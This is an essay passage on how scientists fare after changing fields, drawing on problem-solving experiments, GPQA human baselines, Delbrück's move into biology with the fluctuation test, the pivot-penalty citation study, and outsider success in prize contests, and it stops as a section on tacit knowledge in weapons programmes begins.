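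*How do experts solve unfamiliar problems* (Schraagen, 1989), a pilot for Schraagen's later work, asked five experienced experimenters and six novices to design a test of whether people can identify colas by taste. Schraagen checked their answers against a list of 71 points that a good design might cover. The experimenters, none of whom had studied taste, mentioned 17 points on average, and the novices mentioned 8. One experimenter, a physicist, mentioned 15, more than any novice.

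Everyone in the pilot presumably knew about cola, so knowledge of the drink probably doesn't explain the experimenters' lead. They mentioned more things that could spoil the test and more ways to prevent them, such as hiding the colour of the drinks. A result from one physicist can't show what physicists in general would do, but it fits the idea that scientists learn to look for flaws in an experiment and can do so in other sciences.

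Participants in the second study had no easy experiment to copy. Dinsmore, Zoellner and colleagues (2021), in *Profiles of Experts' Cognitive and Metacognitive Processing during Performance*, gave 11 professors of biology, chemistry, physics and psychology a closed box with a funnel at the top and a tube at the bottom. When the professors poured in 100 millilitres of water, 200 might come out, or none. After 30 minutes they had to explain what was happening inside. Their approaches were similar in many ways, and all relied heavily on observation, but differences between them seemed to affect how precise the explanations were. The study included no students or engineers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the shared approach came from scientific training.

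Scientists in different fields may learn different general skills. In *Cross-Field Differences in Creative Problem-Solving Skills*, Mumford, Antes and colleagues (2010) gave 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences problems from their own fields. The students' creative problem-solving skills differed by field. A scientist who changes fields might therefore be better than scientists already in the new field at some parts of the work and worse at others.

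### Reasoning in working laboratories

In all these experiments, people work on a problem that someone else has prepared. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar reported on a year he had spent with four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States to see how scientists reason in ordinary work. He interviewed the researchers and recorded their weekly meetings, where they presented results and answered questions from colleagues.

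The scientists Dunbar studied drew 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two came from outside biology. The rest were to work on the same organism or a different one. For example, a researcher who wanted to know what a gene does in one virus might ask what a similar gene does in another. Making such comparisons requires knowing many facts about genes and organisms, which an outsider would lack even with excellent general method.

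More than half of the results in Dunbar's study of scientists were unexpected. The scientists usually suspected a mistake in the method first, and looked for a new explanation if the result persisted. Harrison and Schunn, who cite this work, planted surprising results in both of their problems to see whether graduate students would investigate them. The students explored the factors that produced those results no more thoroughly than other factors, in their own field or outside it. Harrison and Schunn think that established researchers might have explored them more thoroughly.

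Dunbar also found that a laboratory can benefit when its members know different things. In two laboratories, the proteins that researchers wanted to purify stuck to a filter. Everyone in the first was an expert on the bacterium *E. coli*, and they spent weeks trying one remedy after another. Members of the second had trained in several branches of biology and medicine, and they found a solution during a meeting by comparing the problem with ones they had met elsewhere. This is a single comparison, and the laboratories may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that knowledge from a neighbouring field can be useful when a group already includes people who know the details of the problem.

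### Outsiders with access to the web

Outsiders might make up for missing knowledge by looking it up, which scientists can normally do but the participants in Schraagen's and Schunn and Anderson's experiments could not. Some of the best evidence on this comes from GPQA, a test for AI systems that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The team wanted questions so hard that an educated person outside the field could not easily check an AI system's answers, so they measured how well people did.

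People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in a question's field answered 65 percent of questions correctly, or 74 percent after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the specialists later recognised. Those with or pursuing doctorates in other fields answered 34 percent correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

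Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing would give 25 percent. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, the outsiders, who scored 34 percent, knew the answers to about 12 percent of the questions, and the specialists, who scored 65 percent, knew about 53 percent. The real gap may be smaller or larger, since people can often rule out some answers without being sure of the right one.

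Rein and colleagues paid GPQA's question writers more for questions that specialists answered correctly and outsiders got wrong, so the gap between the two groups is larger on GPQA than on typical problems. GPQA also tests only question answering, not the ability to plan or run research. Even so, the outsiders were trained researchers who had a search engine and about half an hour for each question, and they did only a little better than chance. Specialists have an advantage mainly because they know which facts to look for, and a fact is easy to find on the web once you know you need it. The outsiders may also have had too little time to learn the background that makes a search useful.

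### Why a general method can stall

These studies suggest that scientists bring their research method to a new field, but not the knowledge of what will work there. A method that depends on that knowledge makes little progress without it. The evidence that specialists have an advantage is fairly consistent across Soviet farming, taste tests, memory experiments and GPQA, though Harrison and Schunn's study of graduate students did not find one. The evidence that outsiders keep their full method is weaker, because it comes mostly from studies that found no difference between small groups.

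Scientists need knowledge of a field to apply many of their general rules. Schunn and Anderson give the example of Kulkarni and Simon's 1988 rule to investigate surprising phenomena. The rule applies in every science, but a result can surprise you only if you expected something else. Newcomers to a field have few expectations, so either almost nothing surprises them or everything does.

The mathematician George Pólya gave general advice on solving problems, such as thinking of a related problem you have already solved. Schunn and Anderson cite work by Alan Schoenfeld showing that people's success with Pólya's methods depended on how much they knew about the relevant area of mathematics. Someone who has never solved a geometry problem can't think of a related one, however well they understand the advice.

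In the memory experiments, every scientist presumably knew that a test so easy that everyone gets full marks can't show a difference between groups. But to avoid choosing such a test, you have to know roughly how much people remember after an hour or after ten days. Schunn and Anderson therefore counted this skill as domain-specific, even though the principle behind it is general.

Scientists working outside their field can fill a gap in their knowledge more easily when they know it is there. Schraagen's outsider knew that one drink might affect the taste of the next, and also knew that he didn't know what to do about it. He could have asked a taste researcher and had an answer in minutes. In the memory experiments, the program offered the outside psychologists a choice of memory tests, but many of them did not vary it. They didn't know that many findings about memory change with the kind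 of test, so they had no reason to ask about it. Unrecognized gaps like this are a particular problem for anyone who works alone in an unfamiliar field, and AI research agents appear to have them too. A search engine doesn't help much with a question that nobody thinks to ask, but a specialist colleague who looks over the plan might raise it unprompted.

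## What physicists brought to molecular biology

Max Delbrück (1906–1981) had specialist colleagues of that kind at every stage of his move from physics into biology. He was a German theoretical physicist who helped found molecular biology, the study of how molecules carry out heredity and other processes of life. His career shows what one able outsider carried over from physics, what he had to learn, and how long it took.

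### From quantum theory to viruses

Delbrück received his doctorate in 1930 for a thesis on the bond between two lithium atoms. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, traces his turn to biology to 1931, when he spent the spring and summer with the physicist Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a stream of particles in others, and no experiment shows both at once. Bohr called the two descriptions complementary and wondered whether biology had a similar limit, so that nobody could study an organism as a living thing and as a collection of molecules at the same time. Delbrück found the idea "intriguing and annoying", since Bohr did not know much biology. In August 1932 he heard Bohr present it in the lecture "Light and Life", which confirmed his decision to learn biology himself.

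That autumn Delbrück became the theoretical adviser to the physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin, a job he chose because a biology institute was nearby. From 1934, a few physicists and biologists met privately, mostly at his mother's house, according to *Delbruck* in Engineering and Science, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In his Nobel lecture, *A Physicist's Renewed Look at Biology* (1969), Delbrück named the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky as the group's principal teacher in biology. Another member, Karl Zimmer, remembered meeting two or three times a week for ten hours or more.

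In 1935 Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Zimmer and Delbrück published a paper on mutation, for which Delbrück wrote most of the theory. Genes stay remarkably stable although the chemistry around them never stops changing. He proposed that a gene is a molecule whose atoms sit in very stable positions, so that only a large jolt of energy, such as radiation, can shift them and cause a mutation. The paper appeared in an obscure journal, and Delbrück later joked that it got "a funeral first class". It became famous about ten years later, when the physicist Erwin Schrödinger discussed it in his book *What Is Life?*

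By then Delbrück had left Germany, where his attitude to the Nazis had closed off a university career. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation offered him a fellowship he had not applied for, and he went to Caltech to learn fruit-fly genetics. He made little progress. Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog, quotes his complaint that "every genotype was about a mile long". Then he met Emory Ellis, who studied bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage on a layer of bacteria multiplies until it leaves a clear spot visible to the naked eye, so researchers can count phages by counting spots. Delbrück joined Ellis, and in 1939 they published a way to measure how phages multiply.

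Fruit-fly genetics had 25 years of results and its own notation for a newcomer to learn, while phage research had few results that anyone trusted. One early worker described it as a "mud-flat of conflicting reports". With phage, Delbrück could start almost from scratch, using experiments that suited someone good at measurement and mathematics.

In 1940 Max Delbrück began teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology. At the end of that year he met Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor and refugee who also worked on phages. Luria recalled that the conversation at their first dinner was mostly about theoretical physics and "mostly above my head". They then spent two days doing experiments in Luria's laboratory and worked together the following summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory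 near New York.

Delbrück taught the first phage course at Cold Spring Harbor in 1945, and in December 1946 Caltech offered him a chair in biology. It took him three years after Bohr's 1932 lecture to publish on genes, eleven to publish his best-known experiment, and fourteen to get a full-time post as a biologist.

### The fluctuation test

That experiment, which Luria and Delbrück published in 1943, is a good example of a method that moved from one field to another. When phages attack a large culture of bacteria, almost all the bacteria die, but a few survive and their descendants are resistant. Some biologists thought that contact with the virus made the survivors resistant. Others thought that a few bacteria had already mutated by chance and the virus killed the rest. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus.

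Luria had tried to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria, but his results changed from day to day. In February 1943, at a faculty dance, he watched a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. This made him think that the uneven results might be the evidence he needed.

Suppose you grow many separate cultures and then add the virus to all of them. If resistance arises only on exposure, each bacterium has the same tiny, independent chance of surviving. The number of survivors per culture then follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. But if mutations happen while the cultures grow, a bacterium that mutates just before the test leaves one resistant cell, while one that mutated ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures will then have few resistant bacteria or none,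 a few "jackpot" cultures will have very many, and the variance will be far larger than the mean.

Robert Robbins gives an example in his 2001 introduction to Luria and Delbrück (1943), *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*. He divides 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant, into eight groups of eight. If you mix the bacteria first, the groups might contain 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 resistant bacteria, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. If you keep families together, the groups might contain 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

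Luria and Delbrück first took ten samples from a single culture to check that their counting did not add scatter. The mean was 16.7 resistant bacteria and the variance 15, close to equal, as the Poisson distribution predicts. They then tested separate cultures, and in one experiment with 87 of them, the mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431, or 225 times the mean. They found no resistant bacteria in 29 of the cultures. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance of finding none in a given culture would have been less than one in a trillion.

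The empty cultures also gave an estimate of how often mutations occur. The number of mutations per culture should itself follow a Poisson distribution, even though the number of resistant bacteria does not. If cultures have *m* mutations on average, the share with none is

$$p_0 = e^{-m}$$

Here the share was 29/87, or one third, so *m* is about 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 220 million. The standard deviation was 2.8 times the mean, while the theory predicted 1.5. Luria and Delbrück suggested several reasons for the difference, such as a higher mutation rate in fast-growing bacteria. But the results clearly contradicted the idea that resistance arises only on exposure.

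A footnote to Luria and Delbrück's paper reads "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L.", but Luria, the biologist, also contributed to the ideas. He thought of comparing the cultures, and Delbrück, the physicist, sent him the full mathematical theory two weeks after hearing about the idea. Luria had also studied some physics under Enrico Fermi in Rome.

The method physicists brought was mostly probability theory, which they learn early but did not invent. Delbrück and Ellis had already used the Poisson distribution to work out what share of phages produce a spot. Like the algebra that students carried into physics, probability theory is abstract enough to apply to almost anything one can count. But it would have been useless without Luria's knowledge of how to grow and test the bacteria. For instance, he started each culture with only 50 to 500 cells, so that a resistant one was very unlikely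 to be present at the outset. The choice of strain also helped, and Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, point out that another might have given results that were harder to interpret.

### Shorter routes for those who followed

Delbrück and his colleagues made it much easier for other physicists to enter the field. In 1944 he persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on seven phages that infect the same strain of bacteria, so that they could compare results. The phage course taught the techniques in a summer. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in arithmetic with large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions, which was presumably easier for physicists than for many biologists.

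Leo Szilard, who had worked on the atomic bomb, took the course in 1947, when he was 49. He and the chemist Aaron Novick then helped to develop the chemostat, a device that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate for as long as the experimenter likes. It let researchers confirm another prediction of the mutation theory, that the proportion of resistant bacteria rises over time in a growing culture. Luria had been unable to test this in 1943.

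Seymour Benzer, who had a doctorate in semiconductor physics, learned to work with phages at Cold Spring Harbor in 1948. He then spent about two years in Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech and one at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. In 1955, seven years after he started, he published a map of the inside of a single gene.

Francis Crick, a physicist outside the phage group, designed naval mines during the war and moved into biology in 1947. He spent two years studying the material inside cells at a Cambridge laboratory, then joined Max Perutz and John Kendrew, who were trying to work out the structure of proteins with X-rays. He had to learn both the biology and the X-ray theory. In 1953, six years after he switched fields, he and James Watson, a biologist whom Luria had trained, proposed the double-helix structure of DNA.

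All four physicists learned from specialists and kept working with people who knew things they did not. Crick and Benzer each needed six or seven years to produce their famous results. Szilard was quicker, but he contributed an instrument, and building one probably draws more directly on a physicist's existing skills.

### Where Delbrück's physics misled him

Delbrück entered biology hoping to find new laws of physics. In a 1937 memorandum he suggested that the replication of viruses might be merely "a particular trick of organic chemistry". But in *A Physicist Looks at Biology* (1949), he returned to the idea that quantum mechanics, strictly applied, might be unable to describe some features of the living cell, perhaps including replication. The double helix ended that hope, because ordinary chemical bonds explained how a gene could be copied. McKaughan (2005), in *The influence of Niels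 Bohr on Max Delbrück*, warns that people still misunderstand what Delbrück took from Bohr. The idea that biology might reveal new physical laws was more useful as a motive than as a theory, since Schrödinger's book repeated it and attracted many physicists into biology.

Delbrück's group was also slow to see the importance of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute published good biochemical evidence that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one type of bacterium to another. Delbrück had known about the work since 1943, when Avery described it in a letter to his brother, who was at Vanderbilt with Delbrück. Yet the group was not persuaded until 1952, when two of its members, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, used radioactive labels to show that a phage's DNA enters the bacterium while most of its protein stays outside. Hayes considers their experiment less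 rigorous than Avery's.

Luria later admitted that he and Delbrück were "not thinking biochemically" and that they reacted negatively to biochemistry. In a 1978 interview Delbrück said he had learned no chemistry as a student and had to learn it "the hard way later on". But their lack of chemistry is only part of the explanation. Most scientists at the time thought DNA was too simple to carry complex information, and bacterial genetics hardly existed, so a trained biologist could easily have made the same mistake.

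In the early 1950s Delbrück moved again, this time to study how organisms sense their surroundings. He chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, and studied it until his death in 1981. As in his successful phage work, he measured a simple organism carefully and recruited others through summer workshops. The work produced an influential mathematical model of how the fungus adapts to light, but no major breakthrough. Richard Robinson, in the encyclopedia entry *Delbrück, Max*, says that the fungus had too little in common with animals to tell researchers much about animal perception.

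Hayes adds that nobody had made a breakthrough with other organisms either, so the problem may have been harder. He also reports a colleague's view that the group neglected the basic genetics and biochemistry of the fungus and ended up with many models but little strong evidence for them. If so, Delbrück's skill at building models carried over to the new subject, but he again lacked the specialist work needed to determine which models were right.

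### Physics, prestige or money?

Physicists have tended to give physics a good deal of credit. An article in Europhysics News (1986) called their contributions in the 1940s "vital" to making biology experimental. Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, made the narrower claim that the group's main achievement was to bring new standards of experimental design, logic and data analysis to the genetics of microbes. The fluctuation test supports his view, though he was judging his own group.

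Historians and sociologists have looked for causes outside the experiments. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins, in a 1972 study that Hayes cites, used the phage group as an example of a new specialty forming around a charismatic leader. Up to 1953, the group drew about as many recruits from biology as from the physical sciences, so physicists did not build the field alone. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), emphasised the Rockefeller Foundation's money and its influence on what scientists at Caltech and elsewhere chose to study. The subtitle of Keller's *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology* (1990) describes the history as one of "cognitive and political synergy", which allows for causes both inside and outside the experiments.

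Delbrück's career strongly supports Kay's side. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for his year with Bohr and Pauli, his first years at Caltech and half his salary at Vanderbilt, and supported the 1943 paper. Without that money he might never have had time to learn biology. But funding does not explain why the fluctuation test worked, and an unknown author could have made the same argument. Prestige probably mattered more for recruitment, since Schrödinger's fame brought readers to a paper they had ignored for a decade. Prestige did not guarantee results, because Delbrück had far more of it when he worked on the fungus than when he worked on phages.

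Physics also contributed instruments and techniques, which are easier to credit to physics than a style of thinking is. Hershey and Chase used radioactive labels, Thomas Anderson photographed phages with an electron microscope, and Crick and Watson relied on X-ray images that other scientists had made.

### The physicists nobody remembers

Delbrück, Crick, Szilard and Benzer are famous because they succeeded, so we can't tell from their careers how often physicists succeed in biology. Scientists who change subject tend to do less well. Of some 130 people who took the first ten phage courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. The others did not necessarily fail, since some were already biologists and others may have wanted only to learn a technique. The course figures are still more useful than four famous names because they include everyone who enrolled.

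The four were also unusually able. Within about four years, Delbrück worked with or under seven physicists who eventually won Nobel Prizes. General ability may therefore explain part of his success in biology.

Even his record includes failures that biographies tend to pass over. He gave up a doctorate on exploding stars because the mathematics was too hard and most of the research was in English, which he could not yet read. He abandoned fruit flies within months and later dropped a light-sensitive bacterium after a few experiments. His move to phages was by far the most successful of the several he tried.

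## How much scientists lose when they change subject

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, used a database of published papers, which covers nearly everyone who publishes. They measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work and how often other scientists cited the new papers. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new papers had, a pattern Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty.

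### Measuring a change of subject

A *pivot* is a move by a researcher away from the subjects of their earlier work. Hill and colleagues estimate its size from the journals that a paper cites, because chemists mostly cite chemistry journals and virologists mostly cite virology journals. For each author, they count how often the new paper cites each journal, and how often the author's papers from the previous three years did. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the two sets have no journal in common. Pivot size is one minus this number:

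$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the number of references to journal *j* in the author's earlier papers, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the number in the new one.

Suppose that over three years a chemist has cited a chemistry journal 40 times, a general science journal 30 times and a virology journal never. Her next paper has 35 references, and its pivot size depends on which journals they come from.

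| References to the chemistry journal | To the general journal | To the virology journal | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 15 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 15 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 1 |

In the third row, the only journal in common is the general one, so the numerator is 30 × 15 = 450. The two square roots are 50 and 25, and their product is 1,250. The similarity is 450/1,250 = 0.36, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

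Hill and colleagues illustrate their pivot scale with three scientists who published on COVID-19 in 2020. One had studied a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot of 0.18. Another had worked on vaccines and immunity for HIV and influenza and had a pivot of 0.51. The third, who had written about crime in cities and now modelled the spread of the disease, had a pivot of 0.95. Pivots of about 0.5 are ordinary even for scientists who stay within a broad field such as chemistry or medicine. The average is about 0.7 for those who switch to a new field.

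### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 into 20 equal groups by pivot size. They called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5 percent by citations for its field and year, so 5 percent of the papers in an average group would be hits. They also checked what became of 1.07 million preprints, manuscripts that scientists post online before a journal accepts them.

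| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that became hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| Average citation rank, from 0 to 100 | 58 | 36 |
| Preprints that became published articles | nearly all | about two thirds |

The last row shows that the first row understates the problem, because the first row counts only published manuscripts. The chance that a large-pivot manuscript becomes a hit is about 1.5 percent, not 2.2 percent, if a third of them are never published.

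The penalty appears in 93.5 percent of the 153 fields with enough papers to test. The ten exceptions contain 0.18 percent of the papers, and several are in art or computing, where researchers rely heavily on books or conference volumes, so counting journals works badly. Hill and colleagues estimate that switching to a new broad field is associated with a drop of about 40 percent in the chance of a hit, a figure they derived indirectly from how much pivot size rises when people switch.

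Inventors show the same pattern. Hill and colleagues measured pivots in 1.7 million US patents by technology class instead of by journal, and found a penalty in 91 percent of classes. Patents from larger pivots were also worth less to the companies that owned them, judging by how the share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Investors set that price with money at stake, so academic citation habits can't explain the result.

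The penalty has also grown over the decades, in 88 percent of scientific fields and 76 percent of patent classes.

### Does the move itself cause the loss?

Weaker scientists may change subject more often, and their papers would do worse in any subject. Comparing each researcher's papers only with their own other papers removes this difference, and most of the penalty for changing subject remains. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, a researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely than usual to produce a hit, and their largest were 1.8 points less likely. This gap of 3.9 points compares with 5.2 points (7.4 minus 2.2) among all papers, so roughly a quarter of the penalty seems to come from who pivots. In narrower samples, Hill and colleagues found that the same comparison removed between a third and almost half of the penalty.

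Readers may also ignore papers by people they have never heard of. In Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'*, the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu attributes the penalty partly to this kind of bias and partly to the difficulty of learning a new field. To test for the bias, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the editors and readers are much the same. The penalty was 26 percent smaller in this comparison.

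That leaves about three quarters of the effect, but the test can't cleanly separate bias from quality. Some of the 26 percent may reflect weaker papers ending up in weaker journals. And in a journal that covers many subjects, a physicist well known to the physics readers may still be unknown to the biologists.

Scientists also choose when to change subject, and may do so because a project is failing. The failure, rather than the change, might then hurt the next paper. To get around this, Hill and colleagues used 13,455 retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper, usually because its results are unreliable. They followed researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction but had not written it, and compared them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

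Among researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and the chance of a hit paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among all those who had cited it at least once, the changes were 0.025 and 0.4 percentage points. Researchers who relied more on the retracted paper moved further and lost more, as we would expect if changing subject reduces the chance of a hit.

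The retraction test is good evidence that the penalty isn't only a matter of who chooses to move, but it probably overstates the penalty's size. A drop of 0.7 points for a move of 0.037 is equivalent to 19 points for a move from 0 to 1, whereas comparisons within the same person's work give only about 4 or 5. Being forced to move may be worse than choosing to, since people who choose can wait for a good opportunity. But a retraction can also harm researchers who stay where they are, because they have lost a result they were building on, and the calculation attributes that harm to moving.

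A smaller test on psychologists shows how serious this problem can be. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 psychology studies, and 64 failed to replicate. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies moved by only 0.014 of a full pivot, but their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the move implies that a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise. Either it is mostly noise, or the failures hurt these researchers in ways unrelated to changing subject, or both.

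COVID-19 drew scientists to a new subject. Because citations take years to accumulate, Hill and colleagues scored papers from 2020 by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. Pandemic papers scored higher on average than others, as expected given the demand for them. But in both groups, papers scored lower the further their authors had moved from their earlier work.

For pandemic papers, the penalty appeared in about 60 percent of the 111 fields with at least 20 such papers, compared with about 90 percent of fields for other papers that year. Some of the exceptions are probably due to chance, because many fields had few pandemic papers. Specialists may also have had less of a head start on a virus that nobody had studied before.

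### Can collaborators make up the difference?

Delbrück had specialists beside him throughout his move into biology, but working with collaborators did not remove the penalty for changing subject. Pandemic papers had about 1.5 more authors than was typical in their fields, and many of those authors had not worked together before. Larger teams and teams with new members produced more hits, but within each kind of team, papers from larger pivots still did worse.

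This is weaker evidence against collaboration than it seems. Hill and colleagues compare papers by the average pivot of all their authors, so a paper by four virologists with pivots of 0.2 and a physicist with a pivot of 0.9 has a pivot of only 0.34. A paper by an established group and one newcomer therefore counts as a small pivot, while a paper by a team entirely new to the subject counts as a large one. The comparison also groups papers by the number of new co-authors, and a new co-author may know no more about the subject than the others.

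Hill and colleagues also measured how often the journals a paper cites together are paired, compared with chance. Citing two cardiology journals together is conventional, and citing a cardiology journal with an astronomy journal is unusual. Earlier research had found that hit papers typically combine mostly conventional pairs with a few unusual ones. Papers from large pivots had plenty of unusual pairs but few conventional ones, which suggests that newcomers bring new ideas but don't connect them to what the field already knows. This can't be the whole explanation, because among papers with almost equally conventional references, those from larger pivots still did worse.

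### What the citation record leaves out

Citations show how much other scientists use a paper, not how well its author can do research. A competent study of a question that few people care about gets few citations. A newcomer may also do sound work on a question that specialists consider settled. This would show that they didn't know the field well enough, but it wouldn't mean they had lost their research skills.

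Counting journals also measures distance between subjects better than distance between methods. The scientist who went from crime to COVID-19 had a pivot of 0.95, close to the maximum. But the titles of the earlier papers mention self-exciting processes, in which one event makes another more likely, and the spread of viruses through networks. Both ideas apply directly to epidemics, so much of this scientist's mathematics probably carried over. A biologist who learned a new laboratory technique but kept citing the same journals would have a pivot near zero.

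The biggest gap in the evidence is how scientists perform years after a move. Pivot size compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so a physicist who moves into biology and stays there soon has small pivots again. The penalty therefore mostly describes the first papers after a move, and a poor first paper is weak evidence of what its author can do five years later. Dashun Wang, who led the study with Benjamin Jones, told Physics World that changing direction seems to bring a penalty "at least initially". Hill and colleagues got similar results when they compared papers with an author's entire earlier career, but that comparison still mixes newcomers with people who have been in their second field for years.

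Evidence on people who retrain properly is more encouraging. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) follows people who applied for a doctorate in a discipline other than their own. Among those who enrolled, pivoters were on average about 11 percent less likely to graduate at any given time than students who had stayed in their discipline. But larger pivots had no significant link with how many papers students published early on or how often those papers were cited. Universities had selected these students, so the result is weak evidence about applicants in general. It does suggest that part of the loss from changing discipline comes from people finishing late or giving up, which a database of papers can't show.

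*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that an evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, praised the data and breadth of a preprint of the pivot study but raised several concerns. The evaluator questioned the use of journals rather than fields as the unit of measurement. The published version answers this fairly well, since the penalty remained when Hill and colleagues classified references into 154 fields instead. The evaluator also noted that rewards for pivoting may arrive late. Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years, so slow recognition would have to take more than a decade to explain the result. The concern that the study under-explored the benefits of pivoting is harder to answer, because moving into a subject might help science as a whole even if the person who moves gets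 fewer citations for it.

### Where outsiders do better

Some studies find that distance from a subject helps. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems that the laboratories of 26 companies had failed to solve. The companies posted them on InnoCentive, a website that offered prizes to a network of up to 80,000 scientists, and judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. Lakhani (2006) reported that solvers succeeded on 49 of the problems. Solvers were more likely to win the further they judged a problem's field to be from their own expertise.

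Jeppesen and Lakhani's explanation is that people from different fields represent a problem differently, and that the representation can make the problem easy or hard. In an example they borrow from mathematics, a circle of radius 5 around the origin has the awkward equation x² + y² = 25 when points are described by horizontal and vertical distances, but the equation is just "distance = 5" when they are described by their angle and distance from the centre. In one case they cite, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve a problem that a company had been treating as chemistry.

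These contests differ from ordinary research in ways that favour outsiders. The companies' own specialists had already tried and failed, so the remaining problems were disproportionately ones where the field's usual knowledge didn't work. The companies also stated exactly what would count as a solution, so outsiders didn't have to find a good question. A biologist would normally enter a chemistry contest only after seeing something familiar in the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani used a statistical model that allows for this self-selection, but it can't show how a randomly chosen biologist would have done.

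Contests also reward the best attempt, whereas the pivot penalty concerns the average one. If 100 outsiders independently try a problem that each has a 1 percent chance of solving, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. So a company can sensibly invite outsiders even though any one of them will almost certainly fail.

Insiders may also set up barriers that keep capable outsiders away. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that when a leading life scientist died early, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area afterwards and other people published more. An earlier version of the study, which covered 452 such deaths, put the increase from non-collaborators at 8.6 percent. The non-collaborators' new papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly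 cited.

This is good evidence that some outsiders could have contributed sooner, because the death changed who was in charge without changing anyone's skills. But the newcomers chose which areas to enter, and presumably went where they had something to offer. "Outsider" here also means anyone who hadn't worked with the dead scientist, so many of them were probably biologists from a neighbouring area, which is a much shorter move than from physics to biology.

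### Why moving may be getting harder

Benjamin Jones, the economist who led the pivot study with Wang, had earlier proposed that scientists specialise more and more because of what he called the burden of knowledge. Scientists usually have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn than the last. They can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower part of the subject, but narrow specialists then need colleagues who know the other parts. In a 2009 study, Jones found that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

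If a field has 1,000 results that matter for its hardest problems, and students can learn 100 a year, a five-year doctorate covers half the field, and two people who learn different halves cover all of it. If the field grows to 2,000 results, the same doctorate covers a quarter, and it takes four people to cover everything. A newcomer from another field also has twice as much to catch up on, so the penalty for moving should rise over time.

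However, a good theory can replace hundreds of separate facts. A new subject also starts with few facts to learn, which is partly why phage research suited Delbrück better than fruit fly research. On this account, how much a scientist loses by moving depends on how much knowledge the new field has accumulated, as well as on how far it is from the old one.

The growth of the penalty fits Jones's account, though it could have other causes. The Unjournal's evaluator suggested that journals' preferences had changed, so editors might now be less welcoming to outsiders than in 1970. That could explain some of the trend in papers, but not why the penalty also grew in most classes of patents, which don't go through journals.

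## What past weapons programmes show about specialist skill

Hill and colleagues could study only published or patented work. Governments have employed thousands of scientists to work in secret on nuclear and biological weapons, and many of them had to learn skills that no university taught. Because former staff have given interviews and governments have released some records, historians can compare what these scientists knew at the start with how long they took and what they achieved.

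### Skill that people cannot write down

*Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people have not written down, or cannot, and that they usually learn from others or by trial and error. For example, a bread recipe may call for smooth, springy dough, but someone who has never baked does not know how that feels. A chess master's knowledge of patterns is also tacit, as is much of what a good laboratory technician knows.

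In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the historian Michael Aaron Dennis traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". He had a political motive. He feared that governments would take control of science, and he argued that they could never possess knowledge so personal.

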